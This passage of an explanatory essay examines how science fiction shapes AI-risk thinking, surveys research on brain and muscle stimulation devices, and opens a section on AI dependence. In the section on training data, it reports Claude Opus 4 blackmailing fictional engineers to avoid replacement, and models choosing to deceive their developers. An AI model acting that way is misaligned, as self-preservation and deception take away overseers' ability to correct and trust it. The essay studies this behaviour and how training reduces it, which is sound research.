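Yudkowsky makes a broader complaint in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), arguing that correcting for drama isn't enough because even a careful story isn't a forecast. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes or admit to not knowing, but a novelist has to pick one outcome and fill in the details. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody whose hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. He had first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*.

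Details make a story more vivid but less likely to come true. If a story depended on ten independent details, each 80% likely to be right, the whole story would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of coming true.

Yudkowsky also thinks that a film can lead people to start with the wrong question. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put people in pods has picked one possibility out of an enormous number without a reason. He calls the pods a 100-bit proposition, which means that the odds start at about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, or 1 to 10³⁰. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so it would take 98 bits to raise them to 1 to 4, and then only five more to make them 8 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is needed to justify considering the pods at all, and people who got the idea from a film started considering them without it.

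This can happen even to people who know the film is fiction. Yudkowsky noticed that when he mentioned building a very intelligent AI, people would object that this had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as though the war had really happened on another planet. Similarly, people who have seen the fictional Borg expect anyone with a brain-computer interface to be cold and uncompassionate. Yudkowsky admits that he once made the same mistake when he defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel by pointing out that the man had lost most of his hardware, before realising that the man wasn't real.

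The 100 bits apply much more to the pods, though, than to the general idea of machines in control. A story can be almost certainly wrong in its details and still right about its theme. In the example, a claim that kept only two of the ten details would have a 64% chance of being true.

The essay also poses a problem for people who warn about AI by telling stories. *AI 2027* follows a single path for several years before it splits into two endings, and readers may remember its office full of approving creatures but forget that the scenario was only a best guess.

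Fiction's record so far mostly supports the critics. *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (2026) scores well-known stories on how closely they match the way AI developed, though the scores are one person's judgement. The top-scoring story, Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), is about customer support and money and has no machine uprising. People spend years teaching digital creatures to talk and reason, then struggle to keep them running after the company that sold them collapses. The novella scores 8.5 out of 10 for how AI reached the public but only 4.7 for what AI could do. None of the stories has widely used chatbots leading within a few years to agents that discover new mathematics.

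According to Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, Yoshua Bengio doesn't expect AI to cross a threshold into self-awareness, as the defence network Skynet does in *Terminator 2* before it turns on people. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who founded the AI safety organisation LawZero, thinks AI's abilities will keep developing unevenly, and that a system could threaten humanity without being aware of anything. An AI tool trained in virology, for example, could help a terrorist start a pandemic, a risk that people might overlook if they expect the danger to begin with self-awareness.

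### Heffernan and Chiang on who is responsible

In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) argues that the fear of superintelligent machines comes from novels, not science. Turing cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* when he predicted that machines would take control. In the 1960s his wartime colleague I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could control it, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Heffernan thinks Turing read Butler far too literally. *Erewhon* is a satire in which people argue for years about whether a mangle, used to wring out laundry, is too dangerous to keep. In her reading, Butler meant his application of Darwin's theory to machines as a deliberately false analogy.

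Fiction and research then influenced each other. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky while making *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and researchers have since treated HAL, the film's murderous computer, as a goal.

Heffernan attributes the fear's persistence to psychological displacement. In her account, the AI industry damages society and the environment, and the people who run it can't face their responsibility for this, so they unconsciously attach their anxiety to an imaginary culprit, the rogue machine. Meanwhile, investors put billions of dollars into AI when the money could have paid for proven ways of limiting climate change, such as heat pumps and electric trains.

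The history is useful, but an idea that comes from fiction can still be true. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Turing also argued for his prediction, pointing out that machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Anyone who thinks he was wrong has to explain why those reasons are bad, which a better reading of Butler can't do.

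The claim that fear of rogue machines distracts people from other harms is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people across three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. This is good evidence against the distraction argument as it applies to the public, but it is little evidence about the executives and investors Heffernan mostly has in mind.

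Chiang also thinks that people in the technology industry who expect AI to turn on humanity are describing themselves. He told Stone that they are "subconsciously recapitulating the Silicon Valley startup ethos", by which he meant growth at any cost. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he discussed Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that ends up covering the world with strawberry fields, and answered that technology companies already behave this way.

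As an argument that AI won't take over, Chiang's comparison has the same gap as Pinker's remark about alpha males. It explains why some people might believe in the danger, but they could believe it for a bad reason and still be right. The comparison may even make the danger more plausible, because companies decide what their AI systems learn to pursue, and a company that cared only about growth might well build a system that did the same.

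Chiang and Heffernan are more convincing about blame. "The AI did it" is a convenient excuse for a company whose product has hurt somebody, and governments already have ways to punish companies. But holding a company responsible works best while the company can still correct its product, and people who fear a takeover doubt that it will be able to.

### Stories as thought experiments

The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, defends imagination as a way to widen the range of futures people consider. Nobody can estimate the probability of something that has never occurred to them. Yudkowsky says that borrowed stories stop people from using their own imaginations. The two views are compatible, because a hundred stories about very different machines would widen the range even if a single film that everybody has seen probably narrows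 it.

A story is evidence for a scenario only if writers would have been less likely to produce it had the scenario been unlikely. If *H* is the claim that the scenario will happen and *S* is the existence of the story, the odds of *H* after learning of the story are the prior odds multiplied by P(*S* | *H*)/P(*S* | not *H*). A studio would have made *The Terminator* whether or not robots were ever going to attack anyone, so the ratio is very close to 1 and the odds hardly change. The ratio might be somewhat above 1 for a story by a novelist who knew the technology well and was honestly trying to forecast.

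When someone uses a story as an argument, the novelist's skill at forecasting doesn't matter, because readers can check the story's premises. Russell, for example, recommends "The Machine Stops" as an exploration of enfeeblement, not as a prediction that people will live in six-sided rooms. Forster's story depends on three general claims: people stop learning to repair what a machine repairs for them, the repair system can itself break, and people get used to small faults instead of fixing them. An engineer could check all three at a power company. If the company made its staff run the grid by hand twice a year, the first claim would probably be false there, and Forster's conclusion wouldn't follow.

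*The Matrix* fails the same kind of check, because its human farm would use more energy than it produced. Even when a story passes, readers can miss a premise because they are following the plot. Forster's world has only one Machine, and hardly any readers ask why. A society that relied on several systems from rival makers would be much more likely to survive the failure of one. A risk writer who listed the story's premises would have to include the single Machine, and then argue that real societies will end up with a single system.

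### Whether fiction changes what people believe

There is little evidence, in the case of AI, for Bostrom's supposition that fiction shapes people's intuitions. In a survey of Americans about autonomous weapons, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) found that people who had watched a greater number of frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. But when S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues (2016) surveyed 379 older adults, those who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about real ones. People choose which films to watch, so neither survey can show that films changed anyone's mind.

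An experiment at MIT comes closer to showing cause and effect, though it used a short description instead of a story. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 310 people to talk to a chatbot, after telling each person that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. People who expected a caring chatbot found it more trustworthy and effective, although the description did not change the software. Fewer than half of those who were told that it was manipulative believed this. The description also affected the conversation. As Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* explains, people who expect a manipulative machine can start a hostile feedback loop, in which the chatbot answers as they feared it would.

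Researchers read science fiction too, but they don't often mention it in their papers. Philip Jordan and colleagues (2018) searched 5,812 papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, and found references to science fiction in 83 of them, or about 1.4%. This count doesn't measure how much fiction influences the field, because a researcher may cite a film only to enliven a paper, or may have chosen their career because of *2001* and never cite it.

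### Whether stories about hostile AI make language models behave worse

Fiction can influence AI systems more directly, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text that includes thousands of stories about AI. In tests before its release in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened fictional engineers at a fictional company when given information that they might replace it. Anthropic later said the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026).

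Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea by training four small language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Only the training text about AI differed. One model got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, including text about fictional villains such as HAL. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% extra documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's extra documents the AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one, such as deceiving its developers. The extra documents covered situations like some of these scenarios but not others.

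| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, situations the extra documents covered | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The training text clearly affected the models' behaviour, but the good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. The extra bad examples made no difference in situations they didn't cover. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, the kind that turns a raw model into an assistant. Afterwards, the model trained on extra bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because behaviour that appears often in a model's training text is easier to train away. The model trained on extra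 good examples still behaved best. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, it made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

These were small models that answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers trained only one of each kind. The results also don't isolate the effect of fiction, because the extra documents included news articles, lectures and research papers as well as science fiction, and the filter removed discussion of AI in general. Models also train on papers and essays that warn about deceptive AI, so people who write about AI risk may contribute to the problem along with novelists.

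Anthropic's own research used larger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters usually do. In support, they found that the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. They then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

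The improvement is good evidence that stories can help. It is weaker evidence that science fiction caused the original behaviour, because Kutasov and colleagues didn't train a version of Claude without science fiction for comparison. They also blame a gap in their own safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats rather than tasks in which the model acted by itself. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But the company adds that its checks can't yet rule out Claude taking catastrophic action in some other situation.

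The kind of character in a story also seems to affect what a model learns from it. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. None of the characters was a machine. In 100 of the stories, the helper gives subtly harmful advice after the other person insults them. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. When all 6,000 stories were harmless, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. In further experiments, models picked up habits more readily from helpful, polite characters than from dismissive ones, apparently because the helpful characters were more like the assistant the model had learned to be.

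If this holds for the novels and scripts in ordinary training data, the Terminator may be a less harmful influence than HAL, who is courteous and useful until the crew decide to disconnect him. This is a guess, because the experiment used very short stories and gave them to a model that had already finished its main training.

Developers could remove such stories, but the results from the four small models suggest that adding better ones would be more effective. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) explores keeping the bad examples but marking them. The researchers trained a model with 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on documents about AI systems that cheat and deceive, and labelled that behaviour as belonging to a special mode. The aim is for the model to learn from the documents without treating them as a guide to its normal behaviour.

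Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in people and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that it matters much to the people affected whether a model that threatens an engineer is imitating HAL or really wants to survive. "In terms of the outcome on us, what's the difference?" she asked Stone. The difference does matter for how developers might fix the problem, since a model that has learned a bad role from stories may be able to learn a better one. It is also relevant to Heffernan's complaint, because Anthropic's explanation puts some of the blame on science fiction, even though Anthropic, not the novelists, chose the text it trained Claude on.

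## How far devices can control nerves, muscles and moods today

The view that machines would take bodies by force and the case for merging with machines both assume that a device can send fairly precise signals into the nervous system. Existing devices can make a hand close, upset someone's balance, calm a tremor and perhaps relieve some people's depression. But no device has made a person perform a skilled task while resisting, or given anyone a particular opinion. Researchers have been stimulating the brains of awake animals and people for about a century, and some of the most dramatic results are more than fifty years old.

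### Delgado's bulls

José Delgado, a Spanish physiologist at Yale University, built radio-controlled devices that stimulated the brain through implanted electrodes. In his best-known demonstration, he stood in a bullring in Córdoba with a cape in one hand and a transmitter in the other. When a bull charged to within two or three metres, he pressed a button and the bull skidded to a halt. *The Forgotten Era of Brain Chips* (Horgan, 2005) dates the demonstration to 1963 and describes the front-page story that followed in *The New York Times*. Delgado gave the year as 1964 in a chapter for a Spanish encyclopedia of bullfighting. *The Missing Manuscript of Dr. Jose Delgado´s Radio Controlled Bulls* (Marzullo, 2017) translates and examines that chapter.

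The chapter describes Delgado's experiments on two bulls. He stimulated one, Cayetano, in the left caudate nucleus, a region involved in controlling movement. At 0.5 milliamps the bull turned its head to the left, at 0.7 it walked in a full circle, and at 0.9 it circled faster. Stimulating the right side sent it the other way. Lucero, the bull in the famous photographs, stood still for as long as the current was on, breathing and blinking normally, and charged again once the current stopped.

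Delgado thought he had switched off the bull's aggression, but critics thought he had only interfered with its movement. His own account mostly supports the critics. The same kind of stimulation made a feeding bull stop chewing and a walking bull stop walking, so the effect wasn't specific to aggression. Lucero's immediate return to the attack also suggests that it had still wanted to charge. Delgado did report that after repeated stimulation the bulls tolerated people in the ring for several minutes, which might mean their mood had changed, but they could also have been tired or confused. He tried to make docile bulls aggressive and failed. He never published a formal paper on the bulls, and Marzullo found no sign that anyone had examined their brains to check where the electrodes were.

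Delgado also implanted electrodes in about 25 people, most of whom had schizophrenia or epilepsy that other treatments hadn't helped. When he stimulated one man's motor cortex, the man's fist clenched even though he tried to resist. "I guess, doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will," the man said. Another patient turned his head from side to side under stimulation and explained that he was looking for his slippers. He didn't notice he was being controlled, so asking him wouldn't have revealed it.

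Emotions were harder to control. When Delgado and two colleagues stimulated the temporal lobe of a woman who was calmly playing the guitar, she flew into a rage and smashed the guitar against a wall. But results varied a lot between patients, and even in the same patient from one time to the next. Controlling an assassin remotely would require directing aggression at a specific target, but Delgado told Horgan that stimulation could only increase or decrease it.

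### Cold War experiments and steered rats

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried to control people's minds by cruder methods. In 1953, after allegations that communist governments had brainwashed American prisoners of war, its director authorised the MKUltra programme. The Harvard Gazette's *Life-changing brain tech, but with a chilling caveat* summarises Lukas Meier's review of the programme, a 2025 paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights. In one project, researchers tried to change people's personalities by playing them recordings on a loop, including during drug-induced sleep. In another, they gave people strong electric shocks several times a day for weeks. Some of these people lost important memories, a second language, or the ability to walk or eat without help.

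MKUltra damaged people badly, but as far as anyone knows it never gave the CIA reliable control over their behavior. The record is incomplete because the agency destroyed most of the files in 1973. Meier warns that the technological limits that helped defeat these attempts may not stop future ones. That worry is reasonable, although the failure of drugs and shocks is weak evidence about what electrodes could do.

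In 2002, Sanjiv Talwar, John Chapin and colleagues at the State University of New York steered rats by remote control. They put electrodes in the parts of each rat's brain that register touch on the left and right whiskers, and another in a pathway that produces a feeling of reward. A pulse on the left side was a cue to turn left, and if the rat did so, the operator gave it a pulse of reward. Operators guided five rats this way from up to 500 metres away, directing them up ladders and across brightly lit open spaces, which rats usually avoid.

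The rats walked, climbed and balanced on their own, and the operator used the electrodes only to give them directions and reward them for following. This achieved much more than Delgado's experiment with the circling bull because it used skills the animals already had. It also suggests that a machine with access to someone's brain would do better to control what the person wants than to move their limbs.

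Nobody appears to have steered a person like this, but some evidence suggests that people would find the reward hard to give up. The psychiatrist Robert Heath reported in 1972 that a man with an electrode in a similar region stimulated himself by pressing a button up to 1,500 times in three hours, and protested when the researchers disconnected it. Heath was trying to change the man's sexual orientation, and the experiment is now notorious. A person who wants more stimulation won't necessarily obey whoever supplies it, but the supplier might have some power over them, as drug dealers do over their customers.

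### Moving a body from outside

Electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) can move a limb without surgery. Short pulses of current between pads on the skin trigger the motor nerves underneath, which make the muscle contract much as they would in response to a signal from the brain. One pulse produces a twitch, but at a few dozen pulses a second the twitches merge into a steady pull. A stronger current triggers more nerve fibres, so the muscle pulls harder.

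A current that does nothing to one person may hurt another, because people differ in skin, fat and muscle. Moving a pad slightly can also make a different finger move. So someone has to calibrate the device for each user, usually by raising the current until the muscle moves reliably but painlessly. The settings may stop working within an hour, because muscles tire, and they shift under the pads when the arm turns.

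Even a well-calibrated device is clumsy. To grip an egg, the brain activates small groups of muscle fibres in turn and adjusts them by touch. Electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) activates many of the fibres near the pad at once, which tires the muscle quickly, and it can't easily reach a deep muscle without also triggering the ones above it. Force is a particular problem because EMS can't accurately show someone how hard to press, as Guruvugari, Nith and Lopes (2026) explain in *Modeling Perceived Force of Electrical Muscle Stimulation*. They modelled how people remembered the forces EMS produced, and correcting for this improved the typical person's recall by about 35%.

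Another technique, galvanic vestibular stimulation, acts on balance. Pads behind the ears pass a weak current through the balance organs, so the wearer feels a tilt that isn't there and sways to compensate. Taro Maeda and colleagues in Japan showed in 2005 that an operator could use this to make people veer left or right as they walked. But it only changes the direction of a walk the person has already chosen to take, and people can usually correct for it by looking where they are going.

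An exoskeleton is a motorised frame worn on the body that moves the wearer's limbs and can be stronger than their muscles. Hospitals use exoskeletons to help people walk again, and some warehouses use them for lifting. The powerful ones are heavy, rigid and hot, and some users need help getting into them. Forcing someone into one would take a lot of effort, and people nearby would notice.

### What the builders of these devices worry about

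*Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-day meeting where 24 experts listed 118 problems with devices that control the body. They grouped the problems into ten "grand challenges", although the paper has 13 headings, ranging from the weight of motors to cultural attitudes about the body. Many of the participants build these devices, and the paper acknowledges that the meeting could have included more people with a less positive view. It is therefore more useful as a list of unsolved technical and social problems than as a judgement of whether people should want such devices.

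Several of the problems concern agency, the sense of being the one who acts. Nearly any driver would want a car to brake for a pedestrian, but some wouldn't want it to brake for a small animal because they would rather avoid being hit from behind. An exoskeleton could similarly add unwanted force when its wearer bends down to lift a child gently, if it misclassifies the movement as exercise. Mueller and colleagues want instruments that measure how much in control a person feels from moment to moment, so that the device can adjust. They also point out that people who don't trust a device may tense their muscles, which makes it harder for the device to move them. A device designed for willing users might therefore work much less well on unwilling ones.

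The paper warns that electrical muscle stimulation can strain muscles and cause burns, and that it is unclear who would be responsible if a faulty device swung someone's arm into a bystander. It suggests a kill switch for every system as a relatively easy first step, but a switch doesn't help people who are afraid to use it. One existing prototype moves a typist's hands away from the keyboard to enforce breaks, and the paper describes a hypothetical employer who overrides the breaks when a deadline is close. The typist could still switch the device off, but might lose their job for doing so.

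The paper also describes uses that take abilities away, such as an EMS suit that can temporarily disrupt the wearer's legs to simulate an injury. This is easier than making the legs walk, because almost any strong contraction at the wrong moment will spoil a step, while walking requires many muscles to contract in the right order. A device would need much less precision to stop people from doing something than to make them do it. Delgado's bulls and the MKUltra victims fit this pattern.

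### Systems in which an AI model chooses the movements

In most electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) systems, a programmer decides in advance what the body will do. *Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chooses the movements. The user wears camera glasses and a suit that tracks posture and stimulates muscles, and can ask for help with a task such as opening an unfamiliar window. The model identifies the window, describes how to open it, breaks the description into movements, and picks stimulation commands from a list. Separate software with no AI model then checks the commands against the limits of human joints. For one window, the model proposed turning the wrist 180 degrees, which is beyond a wrist's range, so the software spread the turn across the elbow and shoulder.

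The researchers compared the system's commands for 12 tasks with commands that experts had written by hand, and gave penalty points for each difference. The full system averaged 15.4 points, against 45.6 for GPT-4.1 with only a basic list of possible movements. Its commands never matched the experts' exactly, and it took about 24 seconds to produce a plan.

The researchers then tested the system on 12 people, who each tried six tasks, such as opening a childproof pill bottle or taking photographs with a disposable camera. To avoid the delay, the researchers generated the commands beforehand, and one of them triggered the commands when the participant asked for help. Participants succeeded in 92% of the 72 trials. In five of the six tasks, the researchers had deliberately made the first set of commands wrong. The system might turn a participant's neck instead of their hand, or shake the hand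 that wasn't holding the spray can. Participants still succeeded in 90% of those trials, either by asking the system to try again or by working out which movement was intended.

That is a good result for a teaching device, but it is weak evidence that it could control someone, because the participants aimed the tools, supplied the force that EMS couldn't, and ignored instructions that made no sense. The full system also asks for confirmation before it starts, and it stops if the user says so or moves the other way. If somebody removed those safeguards, the suit would still move the wearer clumsily, and the wearer would be resisting.

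A more recent prototype, Human Operator, gives a different AI model a similar role. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Human Operator*, Anthropic's Claude takes spoken requests and camera images and decides how to stimulate the wearer's fingers and wrist. Euronews reported that the team built it in a 48-hour hackathon, where it won a prize. The prototype is better evidence of how easily people can now build such a system than of how well one works.

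GPT-4.1 was already well behind the leading models by late 2026. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes about windows and pill bottles, but it wouldn't make the pads more precise or the suit easier to wear. In the University of Chicago's *When AI Meets Muscle*, the developers describe the equipment as a kind of superhero suit for the laboratory, not for everyday life.

Some researchers are designing systems that leave more of the decision to the user. *MyoAction* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) detects when someone has begun to move, then stimulates the muscle to speed up the movement. Participants kept their sense of agency even in trials where they had to decide whether to act or hold back. The system in *Adaptive Electrical Muscle Stimulation Improves Muscle Memory* (Choudhary, Nith and colleagues, 2025) moves a learner's fingers through a whole sequence when the learner makes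 many mistakes, but corrects only the wrong fingers as the learner improves.

### Reading from the brain

Brain-computer interfaces have improved most at reading brain activity. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on fine threads, which a robot inserts into the part of the brain that controls hand and arm movements. The company had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, though some press reports put the number at about a dozen. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that US regulators have approved the company's first pivotal trial, the kind that could support an application to sell the device. The implant only records brain activity, so it doesn't move the user's body or produce sensations.

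Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects Neuralink's own figures, reports that several participants have controlled a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, the average range for an able-bodied person with a mouse, and that one has exceeded 10. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters. Implants that decode attempted speech can be faster. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on MIT's website, describes a 2023 system that reached 62 words a minute but got almost a quarter of them wrong. A year later, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported a slower system, with 256 electrodes, that let a man with motor neurone disease communicate with about 97% accuracy.

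| Method | Words per minute | Words wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication aids without an implant | 10–15 | Not given | *Superintelligence, Superintimate* |
| Typing by imagined finger movements | Up to 40 | Not given | Tesla Mag |
| Decoding attempted speech, 2023 | 62 | 24% | *Superintelligence, Superintimate* |
| Decoding attempted speech, 2024 | About 32 | About 3% | Card and colleagues |

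Ordinary conversation is about 150 words a minute, so these systems are still slow, but they are life-changing for someone who can't speak. Neuralink has recorded more than 50,000 hours of brain activity from its participants, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. The systems also need less setup than before. In one experiment, the company moved a decoding model from one participant to another with 99% of it unchanged, and the transferred model outperformed the second person's existing decoder.

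Reading brain signals works well partly because the user is trying to make it work. Software can find a pattern in noisy signals even if nobody understands what each neuron is doing, and a user who sees the cursor drift can correct it. Writing signals into the brain is harder because the device has to produce a pattern that the brain will interpret as intended. A single electrode affects many neurons at once, and they may have little to do with each other. The device's effect also has to be checked, usually by asking the patient.

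### Writing sensation and movement

The most successful device for sending signals into the nervous system is the cochlear implant, which converts sound into electrical signals and sends them to the hearing nerve through about 20 electrodes. More than a million people have received one, and many can follow a conversation, though learning to do so usually takes months. A machine that controlled the signal could in principle make them hear things that weren't there, though playing recorded sounds through a loudspeaker can also do this.

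Vision is much further behind. Electrodes in the visual cortex make people see spots of light, and in 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported that a blind woman with 96 of them could recognise simple shapes and some letters. Neuralink's vision implant, Blindsight, was awaiting regulatory approval in January 2026, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*. Musk expects its resolution to be low at first. The pods in *The Matrix* would have to supply the signals that normally come from about a million nerve fibres in each eye, and block the real ones.

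The closest thing to the spinal chip in *Upgrade* is a system that Henri Lorach and colleagues in Switzerland described in 2023. It was implanted in Gert-Jan Oskam, who had injured his spinal cord in a cycling accident more than ten years earlier. Implants over his motor cortex record brain activity when he intends to move his legs, software decodes it, and a stimulator on his spinal cord activates the muscles. He can stand, walk with crutches and climb stairs. The stimulator could presumably move his legs without his intending it, but he wouldn't walk unless he cooperated. His injury was incomplete, and he still has to balance and support himself.

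### Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places thin wires deep in the brain and connects them to a battery-powered device in the chest. For Parkinson's disease, the device usually sends more than 100 pulses a second to a small region that helps regulate movement. In 2009, Frances Weaver and colleagues reported a trial with 255 patients. After six months, those with stimulators had gained an average of 4.6 hours a day of good movement, while those on the best available drugs had gained none. The stimulator suppresses abnormal brain activity that interferes with movement, but the patient still chooses which movements to make.

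The stimulation can also affect mood and behaviour. Some patients have become manic, and some have said they no longer felt like themselves. Meier's paper describes a patient in 2006 who had no criminal record but broke into a parked car when the stimulator was on, and returned to normal when it was off. Nobody intended this effect, and Meier told the Harvard Gazette that researchers couldn't produce such an effect at will because they couldn't predict which stimulation would cause it.

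Depression is a better test of deliberate control, since doctors set out to change the patient's mood. In 2017, Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues reported the largest trial, in which surgeons implanted electrodes in a brain region associated with sadness in 90 patients. For six months the devices were on in only 60 of them, and the patients didn't know which group they were in. About 20% of those receiving stimulation improved substantially, compared with 17% of the others. Roughly half had improved after two years, but by then everyone was receiving stimulation, so there was no comparison group.

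Brain stimulation may treat depression better when the site is chosen for each patient. In 2021, Katherine Scangos and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, spent several days stimulating different parts of one woman's brain to find where it relieved her symptoms. They also found a pattern of brain activity that appeared when her symptoms were bad, and implanted a device that detects it and responds with six seconds of stimulation, up to 300 times a day. Her depression lifted within months. This is only one patient, and the method relied on her describing how she felt at each step.

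Her device is a closed-loop system, which reads brain activity and adjusts its stimulation in response. Delgado built an early one for a chimpanzee named Paddy. Whenever it detected a certain signal in her brain, it gave her an unpleasant sensation, and within six days the signal had almost disappeared. She also became quieter and less motivated. Closed-loop devices for Parkinson's disease track a brain rhythm that tends to strengthen as symptoms worsen. Carina Oehrn and colleagues reported in 2024 that such a system roughly halved the time four patients spent with their most troublesome symptom, compared with constant stimulation. US regulators approved a commercial version in February 2025.

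In a narrow sense, these machines already control people. They adjust the current reaching the brain from second to second without anyone approving each change. But a doctor sets the upper and lower limits, and the patient has agreed to the treatment. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that software that keeps learning could gradually drift from the behaviour doctors approved, and that neither the patient nor the doctor could see why it had made a particular decision. That seems a realistic concern. The essay's claim that there are "no practical obstacles" between treating depression this way and nudging people's thoughts is much less convincing, because the results of the depression trial are a considerable obstacle.

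### Ultrasound

When Altman's company Merge Labs launched in January 2026, it presented research plans for its ultrasound interface but no results. The best evidence so far comes from earlier academic work by some of its founders. They used ultrasound to detect small changes in blood flow, which rises where neurons are active. In 2023, Whitney Griggs, Sumner Norman and colleagues reported that monkeys could use such a system to choose among up to eight directions by planning a movement. The method is slower than electrodes because blood flow takes a second or more to respond. Bone also distorts ultrasound, so the monkeys had openings in their skulls. A similar test in a person involved a man who already needed part of his skull replaced and had received a plastic window there.

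The examples above all involve reading brain activity, but focused ultrasound can change it through an intact skull. In 2025, Eleanor Martin and colleagues in Britain used a helmet with 256 ultrasound sources to target a small structure deep in the brains of seven volunteers, and altered activity in the visual cortex for at least 40 minutes. The helmet is impressively precise for a device that needs no surgery. But the volunteers had to lie still while the researchers aimed the beams using brain scans, and changing brain activity is far from producing a chosen thought or movement.

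### Security

Many implants have wireless connections so that doctors can adjust them, and some receive software updates. An intruder might steal brain data or change the stimulation, which researchers call brainjacking. Regulators now treat cybersecurity as a basic safety requirement for these devices. But an intruder could do only what the device can do. Someone who broke into a Parkinson's stimulator might bring back the patient's symptoms or cause distressing side effects. That would be dangerous, but the intruder couldn't make the patient walk to the bank and withdraw money, except by threatening to repeat the attack.

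*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) tested several programs that decode brain signals, using recordings from the scalp. Some passed a mathematical safety check even though small, deliberate changes to the signal made them much less accurate. Information that a decoder had extracted for another purpose could also identify the user 48% of the time, compared with 7% by chance.

Manufacturers can also cause problems for people with implants, even when no intruder is involved. The American company Second Sight got into financial trouble and stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, leaving more than 350 people with devices that nobody would repair.

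### What would bring the devices closer to the stories

Implants in fiction work on almost anyone, almost immediately. Real implants that write to the brain require hours of surgery, then weeks or months of adjustment guided by the patient's reports of what has changed. An unwilling patient could refuse to report changes, or lie about them. Even the rats needed training. In *Upgrade*, a newly implanted chip controls a man's body well enough to fight several men at once. The best real equivalent helps a determined man walk on crutches.

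Neither faster progress in reading neural signals nor a more capable model controlling the same electrodes would close this gap by itself. Testing a muscle stimulator on volunteers who try to resist it would be more informative. They would earn a bonus for every minute it failed to make them pour a glass of water. If it succeeded with most of them, without causing pain or needing long calibration, that would suggest further engineering could make it possible to hijack a body.

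To show that a device can control the mind, researchers would have to name a specific choice in advance, such as which of two charities a patient would give money to, and then change it by stimulation. Neither the patients nor the people testing them would know when the current was on. A large effect in one patient would be interesting, but it might depend on months of searching for the right spot in that person's brain. If the same settings worked on a second group of patients the researchers had never studied, the technique would no longer depend on the cooperation that every current treatment needs.

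## Whether relying on AI weakens people's abilities

Dependence on AI requires no implant, so researchers can already study it in schools, hospitals and offices. The argument about enfeeblement rests on the assumption that people who let machines do their work become less able to do it themselves. Relying on machines could enfeeble people in three ways. They may get worse at a skill they had, never learn one because a machine was available from the start, or keep a skill but stop wanting to use it. The third is closest to Stuart Russell's worry.

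In most studies, people use an AI system and then take a test without it. A bad result is hard to interpret because someone who fails may have lost the skill, never learned it or given up. The evidence is strongest for failure to learn, and much weaker for lost skill and lost motivation.

### Experts who get less practice

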